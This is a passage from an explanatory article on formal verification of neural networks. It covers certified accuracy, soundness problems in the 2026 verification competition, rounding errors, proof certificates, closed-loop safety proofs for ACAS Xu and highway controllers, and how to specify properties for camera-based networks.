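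### Standard accuracy and certified accuracy

A fairer measure counts all test images instead of a filtered selection. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proven local robustness within a given radius.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method of certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

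| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

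CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 8/255 means every colour value may change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

The gap between the two accuracies has different causes in different networks. For the normal network at 8/255, the gap is almost 22 percentage points, but the verifier timed out on only 1.34% of the images. Even with unlimited time, the verifier could raise the certified accuracy to no more than 36.83%. The rest of the gap comes from images that the network classifies correctly but for which a counterexample exists, so closing it would require a better network.

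For the wide network at 2/255, the verifier is the larger problem. If it had resolved every timeout, the network's certified accuracy could be between 60.28% and 74.61%. This network is more accurate than the normal one in ordinary tests, but its certified accuracy is lower, and the verifier timed out on it more than twice as often. An engineer who needs proofs might therefore choose the less accurate network without knowing whether it is more robust.

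In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. The normal network at 8/255 also misclassifies about 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, whereas ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy. Proving that this network's answers are stable would therefore be of little use in a vehicle.

### Transformers and GPT-type models

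Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent vision systems, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. An attention layer computes weights for how strongly each part of the input should influence every other part, then multiplies these weights by values that also depend on the input. A verifier has to bound these products and the exponential functions used to compute the weights.

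For this reason, the α,β-CROWN team simplified the competition's two vision transformers. The models have two or three layers, with three attention heads in each. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed scaling after training. The models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Researchers have begun to apply related methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) certifies individual heads in that version, one at a time. For example, it can bound a head's direct contribution to the difference between two next-word scores, with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed. It does not certify the whole model's output.

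*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the whole of GPT-2 and tests whether the predicted next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same under small changes to the model's internal representation of the input. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. With its safety multiplier set to 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong. The researchers raised the multiplier to 2 and then found no errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. These checks support the choice of 2 but don't strictly prove that the certificates are correct. The property is also far from everyday use, because replacing a word replaces its entire representation instead of shifting it slightly.

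Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT (2026), in which the developers of NeuralSAT work towards enclosing the possible values inside large GPT models.

*Veriphi* (2026) describes BEAVER, a verifier that systematically explores the texts a language model can generate. It handles constraints that, once violated, stay violated however the text continues, so when the beginning of a text violates one, the verifier can discard every continuation. Such constraints are closer to what a user cares about, but checking them is a different task from proving that an answer stays the same over a region of inputs.

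### How a wrong verdict comes to light

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised at least one answer from eight of the thirteen tools: 955 from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, 2 from SobolBox, and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN.

That table, headed "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", counts false proofs together with reported violations for which the tool gave no valid counterexample. Agate's developer, David Shriver, explains that a last-minute bug in its counterexample code made many of its counterexamples invalid, so its 955 penalties don't mean 955 false proofs. The totals alone don't show how many of the other tools' penalties were for false proofs.

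The table also misses some errors. Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so the organisers can refute a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns 10 points.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances and received full points, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This is surprising because ACT proved only 35 instances of the CIFAR-100 benchmark and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's 77 additional proofs could be correct, but the vision transformer benchmark's proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers.

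SobolBox is an even clearer case, since its developer states that its positive results are unsound. It samples many inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if these stay within the limits. This tests the property without proving it, but the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and gave it full marks on two benchmarks. NNV and its successor n2v likewise include a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

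Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. One turns 3-SAT problems into networks, much as proofs that verification is NP-complete do. Half of its 100 problems have a solution and half don't. Four tools answered all of them correctly, including problems with as many as 100 variables. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark.

SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, includes properties with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. A buggy verifier may report such a property as proven, and the designers can recognise the error because they planted the counterexample. α,β-CROWN answered all 60 instances, with 14 proofs, 45 counterexamples and one penalised answer. PyRAT also gave 14 proofs but found only 7 counterexamples and left the rest unanswered. PyRAT's result may be preferable for a safety case because none of its answers was penalised.

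### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Some disagreements between tools come from arithmetic instead of bugs. Consider again the small network from the explanation of branch and bound:

z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

The network's highest output is exactly 0.5, so the property z ≤ 0.5 holds. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Under such a rule, one tool could report x = 0.5 as a counterexample while another correctly proved the property, and both answers could be considered correct. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026 to prevent this contradiction.

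A counterexample's input must now satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, and the output must violate the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

The new rule makes the scoring consistent, but the standard program also rounds its results. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas a deployed network usually calculates with 32-bit or even shorter floating-point numbers. A proof about one is not automatically a proof about the other. An extreme example is

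y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, for x between −1 and 1.

In exact arithmetic, y always equals x. But near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the sum back to 100 million and y is always 0. If y were a braking command, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that the car brakes whenever x is 1, even though the deployed network would never brake.

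Ordinary training rarely produces such weights, and typical rounding errors are much smaller. These smaller errors matter when an output is very close to its limit, because the result can then depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. That order may differ between the engineer's graphics card and the chip in the vehicle.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. To cover the deployed program as well, the proof must allow for every rounding error the program can make, or leave a margin larger than their combined effect.

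### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier proves a property, it usually returns only a one-word verdict that the user has to trust. A proof certificate records the proof's steps so that a much simpler program can check them.

The certificate for the small network and the property z ≤ 0.6 would be short. As before, *a* and *b* are the outputs of the two units, and z = a − 2b.

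- For x ≤ 0, a = 0 and b ≥ 0, so z ≤ 0.
- For x ≥ 0, a = x. Adding b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2b ≥ x − 0.5, so z ≤ 0.5.

The verifier had to find where to split and which inequalities to add. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that the inequalities are valid, and that the sums are right. It can do this with exact fractions, which also removes the verifier's rounding errors. Such a checker may be small enough for people to review line by line or verify with conventional methods.

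Certificates would have settled whether ACT's 77 additional proofs were right. But certificates for larger networks can be very long, and they don't fix a badly chosen specification or remove the difference between exact arithmetic and the deployed program. Ladner and colleagues describe certificates as a long-term goal for the competition, so entrants do not yet have to provide them.

### When the weights change

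A proof covers only one set of weights. If developers retrain the network, or store its weights in fewer bits to fit a smaller chip, the old proof no longer applies. This is a problem because retraining is the usual response to a counterexample. The ACAS Xu developers planned to retrain a network that violated property 8, which would have required them to repeat every earlier proof about that network.

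If retraining changes the 2 in the small network to 1.5, the property z ≤ 0.6 still holds, but the certificate no longer proves it, because it bounds 2b and the output now contains 1.5b. If the weight changes to 0.7 instead, the property is false, since x = 1 gives z = 0.65.

The old proof can still save work. With a weight of 1.5, the split at x = 0 remains useful, and the verifier only needs to add half of b ≥ 0 to the whole of b ≥ x − 0.5. Incremental re-verification starts with the final cases of the previous proof, recalculates their bounds, and splits further only where a bound has become too weak. When every split produces two cases, a proof with 1,000 final cases also has 999 earlier ones that the verifier had to bound and then split. If all 1,000 final cases still close, the verifier can skip the earlier 999, about half of the bound calculations, and doesn't have to choose the splits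 again. The saving shrinks as the new weights move further from the old ones.

Two other methods are meant to preserve the old proof. One is to prove the property for a range of weights from the start. In the example, the property holds for any weight of at least 0.8. NNV can analyse changes to weights, but when millions of weights vary at once, the bounds become loose unless the ranges are very small.

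The other method uses a verifier to prove that the new network's output always stays within 0.1 of the original's. The original output never exceeds 0.5, which is 0.1 below the limit, so this proof would show that the property still holds. The 2026 competition introduced a specification language that can describe several networks in one property, so developers can now state such comparisons in a standard format.

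### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

The second-place tool, vibecheck, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from a person's instructions, often without anyone reading every line. It scored 2,278.6 points, 3% fewer than α,β-CROWN, and solved 3,108 instances with no penalties. Their older verifier, nnenum, which doesn't use a graphics card and took part in about half as many benchmarks, came eleventh.

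The agent built Vibecheck from known methods, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and adjustable relaxations, although the developers think its branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards may be new. Previous competitions provided thousands of practice problems, and Bak had years of experience with verifiers. With these advantages, a very small team came close to a tool that builds on a long series of research papers. If others can repeat this, a company with an unusual type of network may be able to build its own verifier instead of waiting for researchers to support that type.

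Certificates are more valuable when verifiers are easy to write. Few people will want to base a safety case on code that nobody has fully read, but they would not have to trust that code if a small, carefully reviewed program checked every proof. The computation needed to run a verifier is harder to reduce. On 60 instances from the certified-training experiment, chosen to include difficult ones, vibecheck left 27 unsolved and α,β-CROWN left 22.

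## From one decision to every future state: proofs about the closed loop

Most properties in the competition concern what a network outputs for a given input, but an accident usually results from a series of decisions. Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching, so they always advise a turn. Whether the turn prevents a collision depends on how sharply the aircraft turns, how fast the intruder approaches, and what the networks advise over the following seconds. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found an encounter in which the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide.

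A closed-loop proof therefore needs equations for the physical system as well as the network's weights.

### Following a whole set of states

A simulation follows one starting state through time, whereas reachability analysis follows a set of them. From the current set of states, a tool computes a set that encloses every output the network can give. It then uses both sets in the equations of motion to compute a set that encloses every possible state at the next decision, and repeats. If none of these sets of states overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for as many steps as the tool has computed. A full analysis also has to enclose the states the machine passes through between decisions.

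As an example, let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and let each decision u shift the vehicle sideways:

x' = x + u, with u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

Here x' is the distance after the step. The two units together compute u = −0.5x, so every step halves the distance. A vehicle that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 metres of the centre after ten steps.

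With plain intervals, however, an x between −1 and 1 gives a u between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two ranges puts x' between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and reaches about 58 metres on either side after ten steps. The result is sound, because the true states lie inside the range, but it can't prove that the vehicle stays on the road.

The intervals include combinations that never occur, such as x = 1 with u = 0.5, because they ignore that the network outputs 0.5 only at x = −1. Ignoring how variables depend on each other also loosens the bounds when a verifier checks a single run. The effect is worse in a closed loop, because each enlarged set becomes the input to the next step and the over-approximation accumulates.

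The remedy is to keep track of how u depends on x. If *s* is the starting position, the first output is −0.5s and the next state is 0.5s. After ten steps the state is exactly s/1024.

A larger network is rarely linear over the whole set, so a tool encloses its output between two lines, for example u = −0.5x + e, where the error e is at most 0.05 either way. A set that extends *r* metres to each side then extends 0.5r + 0.05 metres after the next step. Over many steps, this settles at about 0.1 metres because the loop keeps pulling the vehicle back to the centre. If the vehicle only held its position, the same error would widen the set by 0.05 metres on each side at every step, without limit. How fast over-approximation accumulates therefore depends on the physical system as well as the network.

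### Boxes, zonotopes and star sets

Tools differ in how they represent sets, and Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, survey the main choices. A box stores one interval per variable and loses every relation between them. A zonotope writes each variable as a weighted sum of shared parameters that range from −1 to 1, as *s* did above. A star set also uses shared parameters, but allows any linear constraints on them:

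x = c + V·α, with C·α ≤ g

Here α is the list of parameters, and the other letters are fixed vectors and matrices. If the equations of motion are linear, a step in time changes only c and V. Cutting the set at the bend of a ReLU only adds a row to C and g. Both operations are exact, so a tool that uses star sets can in principle compute the reachable set of a ReLU network and a linear system without over-approximation.

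The difficulty is the number of pieces. Tran and Xiang note that for exact methods based on polytopes, this number grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. In a closed loop, the pieces also multiply from step to step. If the network cuts each set into three, ten steps turn one set into 59,049. Tools can enclose several pieces in one larger set, but this brings back some over-approximation.

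Networks with smooth activation functions can't be split into linear pieces. Verisig instead translates such a network into a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden switches. Flow*, an existing tool for physical systems, can then analyse the network and the machine together.

Closed-loop tools have their own annual competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) is the latest report on its neural network category, which covers networks that control continuous and hybrid systems. The field is smaller than the one for network-only verification, with five tools attempting 12 benchmarks in 2025.

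### A set that the system cannot leave

An analysis of ten steps doesn't cover the eleventh. But in the lane example with the error term, any state that starts between −1 and 1 is between −0.55 and 0.55 after one step. It is still inside the starting range, so the same bound applies to the next step and every step after it. The range from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant, meaning that a state that starts inside it never leaves. Plain intervals would not be enough to prove this, because they only bound the next state between −1.5 and 1.5.

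To prove safety, an invariant must contain every starting state and no unsafe ones, and every step from a state inside it must end inside it.

This is enough to prove the safety of the corrected braking network, the one with a 3 in both units:

a = −ReLU(3v − d) + ReLU(3v − d − 5)

As before, *d* is the gap to the obstacle, *v* is the speed, and full braking is −5 m/s². We assume that the network updates its command continuously. A suitable invariant contains speeds from 0 to 20 m/s and requires a minimum gap at each speed:

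- up to 5 m/s, d ≥ v
- from 5 to 20 m/s, d ≥ 2.5 + v²/10.

A car that arrives at 20 m/s with a gap of more than 60 metres starts inside this set, and the set contains no state with a negative gap. The speed stays in range because the network never makes the car accelerate, and it stops braking once the car is stationary. The remaining step is to check that the gap cannot fall below its lower limit.

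When the gap is at the minimum and the speed is above 5 m/s, 3v − d is at least 10, so the car brakes fully. The gap then shrinks by v metres per second. Under full braking, the v²/10 term in the minimum gap shrinks at the same rate, so the gap never falls below the minimum. When the gap is at the minimum at lower speeds, the network brakes at 2v or 5, whichever is smaller. This is at least v, so the minimum gap shrinks at least as fast as the actual gap. The car therefore never touches the obstacle.

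The same check fails for the faulty network with a 2, which doesn't brake at all at 20 m/s and a gap of 42.5 metres. This car does crash, but a failed check doesn't always mean that a system is unsafe, because a different set might work.

Only the last check in this proof involves the network. It is an output claim that the network brakes hard enough at every state on the limit. The hard part is finding a suitable invariant, which turns a claim about all future time into a claim about single decisions that network verifiers can address.

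### Certificates that are themselves networks

Engineers often express an invariant as a function B of the state that is zero or negative inside the set and positive at every unsafe state. For the car, B is the minimum gap minus the actual gap. If B can never rise from zero or below to a positive value, it is a barrier certificate. Engineers can base the formula for a car and a wall on stopping distances, but a drone with six state variables may have no obvious candidate.

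One solution is to train a second network to serve as B. Training does not guarantee a valid certificate, so a verifier must then check the conditions. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, tested this approach. It combines the certificate, the controller, the equations of motion and the safety constraints into a single network that an ordinary verifier can check. Each task has two such networks, one with a pre-trained certificate and one with a fine-tuned one. The verifier must prove two inequalities, one for the safety constraints and one for invariance, at every state within fixed bounds, not only near one example.

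The cersyve tasks are correspondingly small. They have two to six state variables, and the combined networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, less than a third as many as an ACAS Xu network. The competition used 12 instances.

A related benchmark models a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables and only 275 parameters. Its certificate is a Lyapunov function, which must decrease over time to show that the drone settles at its target. To keep the task simple for verifiers, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore covers only the approximation, and extending it to the drone would require a bound on the approximation error.

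The number of state variables matters so much because the conditions must hold everywhere. Dividing each axis into 100 cells gives 10,000 cells for two variables and 10¹² for six. At a million cells per second, checking them all takes a hundredth of a second for two variables, 12 days for six, and more than 300 years for eight. Verifiers avoid uniform grids and split cells only where their bounds are too loose, but in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

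### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

Bak and Tran set out to prove the closed-loop safety of the 45 ACAS Xu networks over their full operating range. The system issues a new advisory once a second. A weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system is active when the intruder is within 60,760 feet (18.5 km). A state is unsafe if the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

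The assumptions favour the system. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft using the system follows each advisory exactly and at once. A real system must cope with much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

Bak and Tran avoided most of the difficulties of network verification by rounding the state before it reaches the network. Their coarsest grid divides positions into cells 500 feet wide, speeds into steps of 100 feet per second, and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. All states in a cell receive the same advisory, so running the network once gives its output for the whole cell, whatever the network's size or architecture.

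They also worked backwards. The unsafe circle covers less than a ten-thousandth of the area in which the system is active, so they started from there and asked what could lead to it. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing. For each piece, the algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Compute all the states one second earlier from which the advisory in question leads to the piece. The motion during one second is linear, so star sets make this step exact.
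2. Run the networks on every cell that these states occupy, and discard the cells where they would have given a different advisory.
3. Stop if no cells remain, since nothing can then lead to the piece. Stop also if a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, because this completes a path from normal flight to a collision. Otherwise go back another second.

A path found this way applies to the system with rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks. If the aircraft did not collide, they halved the cell size and tried again. They proved that this process ends with either a safety proof for the system with rounding or a collision in the original one.

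Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one case, the intruder is fast and the aircraft is so slow that a turn at the edge of the operating range comes too late. A longer range might fix this. In a second, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's relative angle passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

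Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and found about 17 collisions per batch. In another 100 batches, the aircraft started with vertical separation and gradually lost it. These averaged 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had none. All the collisions in the equal-altitude simulations involved an aircraft flying at 452 feet per second or less, while the backward search found one at 882. Simulations are also usually used to compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce that number and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the encounter from behind.

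The method also proved the rounded system safe against intruders of any permitted speed, but only when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which is faster than an airliner. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran again found a collision in the original system.

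The collisions are stronger evidence than the proof. They occur under ideal conditions, so noisy sensors or slow pilots can't explain them. The proof depends on those conditions and doesn't cover the original networks, although developers could deploy the rounding step with them. The proof also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, together cover 2,400 feet between checks, and the unsafe circle is only 1,000 feet wide. Bak and Tran explain that enlarging the sets could close this gap, but the published analysis doesn't do this.

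Earlier work proved a simpler, related system safe by computing forwards, with both speeds fixed. That proof took 227 hours of processor time for 74 million pieces. For the same two speeds, the backward method proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in about a minute.

### A highway theorem and two networks that fail it

The search through cells is mechanical, but people can also find an invariant by understanding the physics. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) did this for a car that follows another car on a highway. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

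The model has one straight lane. Neither car reverses or exceeds a speed limit. The car in front may accelerate and brake as it likes, up to a maximum deceleration B. The controlled car can always brake with at least a deceleration b, which may be weaker, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The invariant compares where the cars would stop if both braked now:

x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)

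Here x and v are the position and speed of the controlled car, y and w are those of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. The inequality assumes the worst case, in which the controlled car has weak brakes and the car in front has strong ones.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with b = 5 and B = 8. The controlled car needs 40 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 25, so the distance between their positions must exceed L by at least 15 metres. If T is one second and the controlled car keeps its speed until its next decision, it will cover another 20 metres before it can brake. Keeping its speed is therefore safe only if the distance exceeds L by at least 35 metres, and otherwise the car has to brake now.

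The theorem is that the cars never collide if the inequality holds at the start and the controller always either chooses an acceleration that passes such a check or brakes. It holds for trips of any length, whereas the tools in ARCH-COMP analyse a limited period. It also holds for all values of T, L and the other constants, because the proof treats them as symbols. A matching theorem covers a controlled car in front that must accelerate away from the car behind. KeYmaera X checks the proof for the following car in less than a minute.

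This theorem covers every controller that obeys the rule, whether or not it is a neural network. To apply it to a particular network, a verifier must show that the network obeys the rule at every state in the invariant. This is an output claim, but it involves squares of speeds, which most network verifiers do not support. Prebet and colleagues used their own tool, NCubeV, which supports them.

Prebet and colleagues trained a network in a widely used highway simulator to choose between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV listed 14,917 regions of states in which the network breaks the rule, so it did not prove the network safe. Breaking the rule leads to a crash only if the other car then behaves badly enough, so they ran simulations from these regions to look for crashes. They found 538 crashes with the simulator's normal traffic, all of which the car could have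 avoided by braking. They found 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

Much of this comes from the simulator, where cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. It also trained with full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes. In 1,000 test drives with weak brakes and a car in front that braked hard, the network crashed 996 times.

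Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and made cars brake hard at random during training. They also assumed that the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². This network had no crashes in 1,000 test drives behind a braking car, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions in which the network breaks the rule. Simulations started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. The test drives had missed these crashes because they did not start from those states. The analysis covered up to five cars in the lane and also assumed that each car ahead of the controlled car's immediate leader is faster than the one behind it.

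In 221 of the simulations, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which seemed to contradict the theorem. The simulator caused these crashes because it calculates motion in short steps and makes a small error in each. With shorter steps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network's own choices remained.

A larger mismatch was that "brake", in the networks that came with the simulator, only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" sets the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. The theorem doesn't apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues trained new networks that control the acceleration directly. The same invariant can also be used at run time to override a network that breaks the rule.

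### What these proofs depend on

In all these cases, a few numbers describe the state. An ACAS Xu network receives five, and the highway rule needs only the positions and speeds of two cars. Someone could also write down how these numbers change, because the aircraft turns at fixed rates and the cars accelerate within fixed limits. If the real machine behaves differently from that description, the proof does not apply to it, as the "brake" command shows.

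The networks were small too, with 300 units each in ACAS Xu and 32 in the second highway network. Size is easier to overcome than the other two limits. When a tool rounds the state and runs the network on every cell, a network with ten times as many weights takes roughly ten times as long, but one more state variable with 100 possible values can make the search 100 times as long. An invariant based on physical insight, like the comparison of stopping points, removes the need for this search when proving the closed-loop theorem, but the verifier still has to check the network at every state in the invariant.

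Both case studies also give the network the exact positions and speeds. A network that drives by camera receives thousands of pixel values instead, and the equations of motion do not determine what the next image will look like.

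## Specifying unsafe behaviour when the inputs are images or language

"Brake whenever a pedestrian is ahead" is a clear rule for a driver, but a verifier can't check it in that form, because a specification has to state the allowed inputs as constraints on the numbers the network receives. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" is a range of angles. For a camera network, no known formula separates the arrays of brightness values that show a pedestrian from those that don't. Developers train networks for this task because they can't write such a formula. A faster solver doesn't help, because it would still need those constraints.

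One option is to allow every possible image, but the proof then fails for reasons unrelated to driving. Cheng and colleagues, who studied a driving network from Audi, report that this approach always produces counterexamples far from anything a camera would record, such as images without texture, and that experts reject them.

### What local robustness leaves out

A local robustness proof starts from a real photograph of a pedestrian and covers only images close to it, so the engineer doesn't have to define a pedestrian.

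But suppose she is wearing a dark coat in front of a white wall. If she moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat change from nearly white to nearly black. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the new image is far outside a radius of 8/255 of the first, the largest radius in the certified-training experiment. A proof for the first image therefore doesn't cover the second, and it doesn't show that the network was right about the first.

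In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to prove local robustness for a small robot car on a Lego road, meaning that small changes to an image move the predicted centre of the track only slightly. They took 385 photographs and trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre in images of 112 by 112 pixels. For changes of up to 0.001 in the normalised pixel values, the verifier NNV could only place the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107. For changes of up to 0.01, the range was the whole image. The team took this as a sign that the network is sensitive, but loose bounds from NNV would give the same result. Of four other verifiers, one returned "unknown" and three stopped with errors.

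Even successful proofs would have covered only images close to the chosen photographs. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that this kind of verification gives no real guarantee for unseen data. Researchers have tried to cover more inputs by learning a description of them from examples.

### A second network that recognises the condition

Audi's network takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car, as a standby for the main system. One desired property is that it never outputs a waypoint far to the left when the road bends to the right. "Far to the left" can be defined using the waypoint's coordinates. To define "the road bends to the right", a person labels images by whether it does, and a second, smaller network, which Cheng and colleagues call an input property characterizer, learns to reproduce the labels.

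The characterizer takes as input the values of the neurons in one of the main network's last layers, rather than the image itself. The verifier searches for a combination of these values that makes the characterizer output "bends right" while the waypoint is far to the left. It doesn't have to analyse the earlier layers, so this method also avoids much of the problem of scale.

The result depends on which combinations count as possible. The team recorded the range of each neuron, and in some cases the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, over training images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. If a neuron's values stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 for these images, the proof assumes they always will. A monitor in the car must give a warning when this assumption fails.

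On these terms, the team proved that the network can't suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on in that case, which seems a more likely mistake, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. For other conditions, the method failed earlier. A characterizer for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the last layers keep only the information needed to compute the waypoint.

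The theorem covers only the images that the characterizer recognises as right-hand bends. Let γ be the probability that an image shows such a bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ. If 10% of images show right-hand bends and the characterizer misses 2% of those, γ is 0.002. At ten images per second, the proof fails to cover one image every 50 seconds on average, although the network may still steer correctly on those images.

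The missed images may also be the dangerous ones, because the characterizer and the waypoint depend on the same neurons. Suppose the early layers turn an unusual right-hand bend into values that normally represent a left-hand bend. The network then steers left, the characterizer reports no right-hand bend, and the proof leaves out this image. The monitor gives no warning either, since the values are in their normal range. The theorem establishes that two outputs of one network agree with each other, but measuring how often both are wrong requires labelled test images.

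### A generated runway in front of the controller

For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the unsafe states are easy to define: the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the centre line. The missing piece is the link between its position and what its camera records. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to supply that link. (This is Sydney Katz, whereas Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

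The controller steers a small aircraft at 5 m/s using a camera on its wing. From each image, a network estimates the distance *p* from the centre line and the heading error θ, and a fixed formula turns these into a steering angle, −0.74p − 0.44θ. The team trained a second network, the generator, to do the reverse and produce a runway image for a given *p* and θ. It has two further inputs, *z*, for whatever else varies between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Joined together, the two networks form a chain:

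(p, θ, z) → image → estimated p and θ → steering angle

The chain has only four inputs, whereas the controller alone takes 128 pixels. The specification can therefore cover all positions and headings in some range, and all values of *z* between −0.8 and 0.8, without mentioning pixels. The team divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed the reachable sets. They proved that an aircraft starting almost anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

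The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a camera may record different ones. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), each was originally a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels. The earlier team reduced the 216,000 values in each image to 128 to make verification tractable.

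To check the generator, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image it can produce. This exposed a serious fault in one candidate, which seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that candidate would have been valid but wouldn't have covered views with a dash. Leaving images out can only make the property easier to prove, so a successful proof is not evidence that the generator is good.

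The same concern applies to the range of *z*. It originally ran from −1 to 1, but the team narrowed it after the first verification results because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends. By their distance measure, this reduced coverage only slightly. But the measure uses the training images, so it can't be used to detect that a skid mark or a low sun is missing from both the training data and the generator.

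A stronger proof would also cover all images within some distance of a generated one. If that distance were large enough to reach every training image, the proof would at least hold for all the images the team had. The paper leaves this combination to future work. The method has become a standard test for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe three benchmarks in the 2026 competition that place a generator in front of another network, including one that uses the taxiing network.

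### Boxes around sentences

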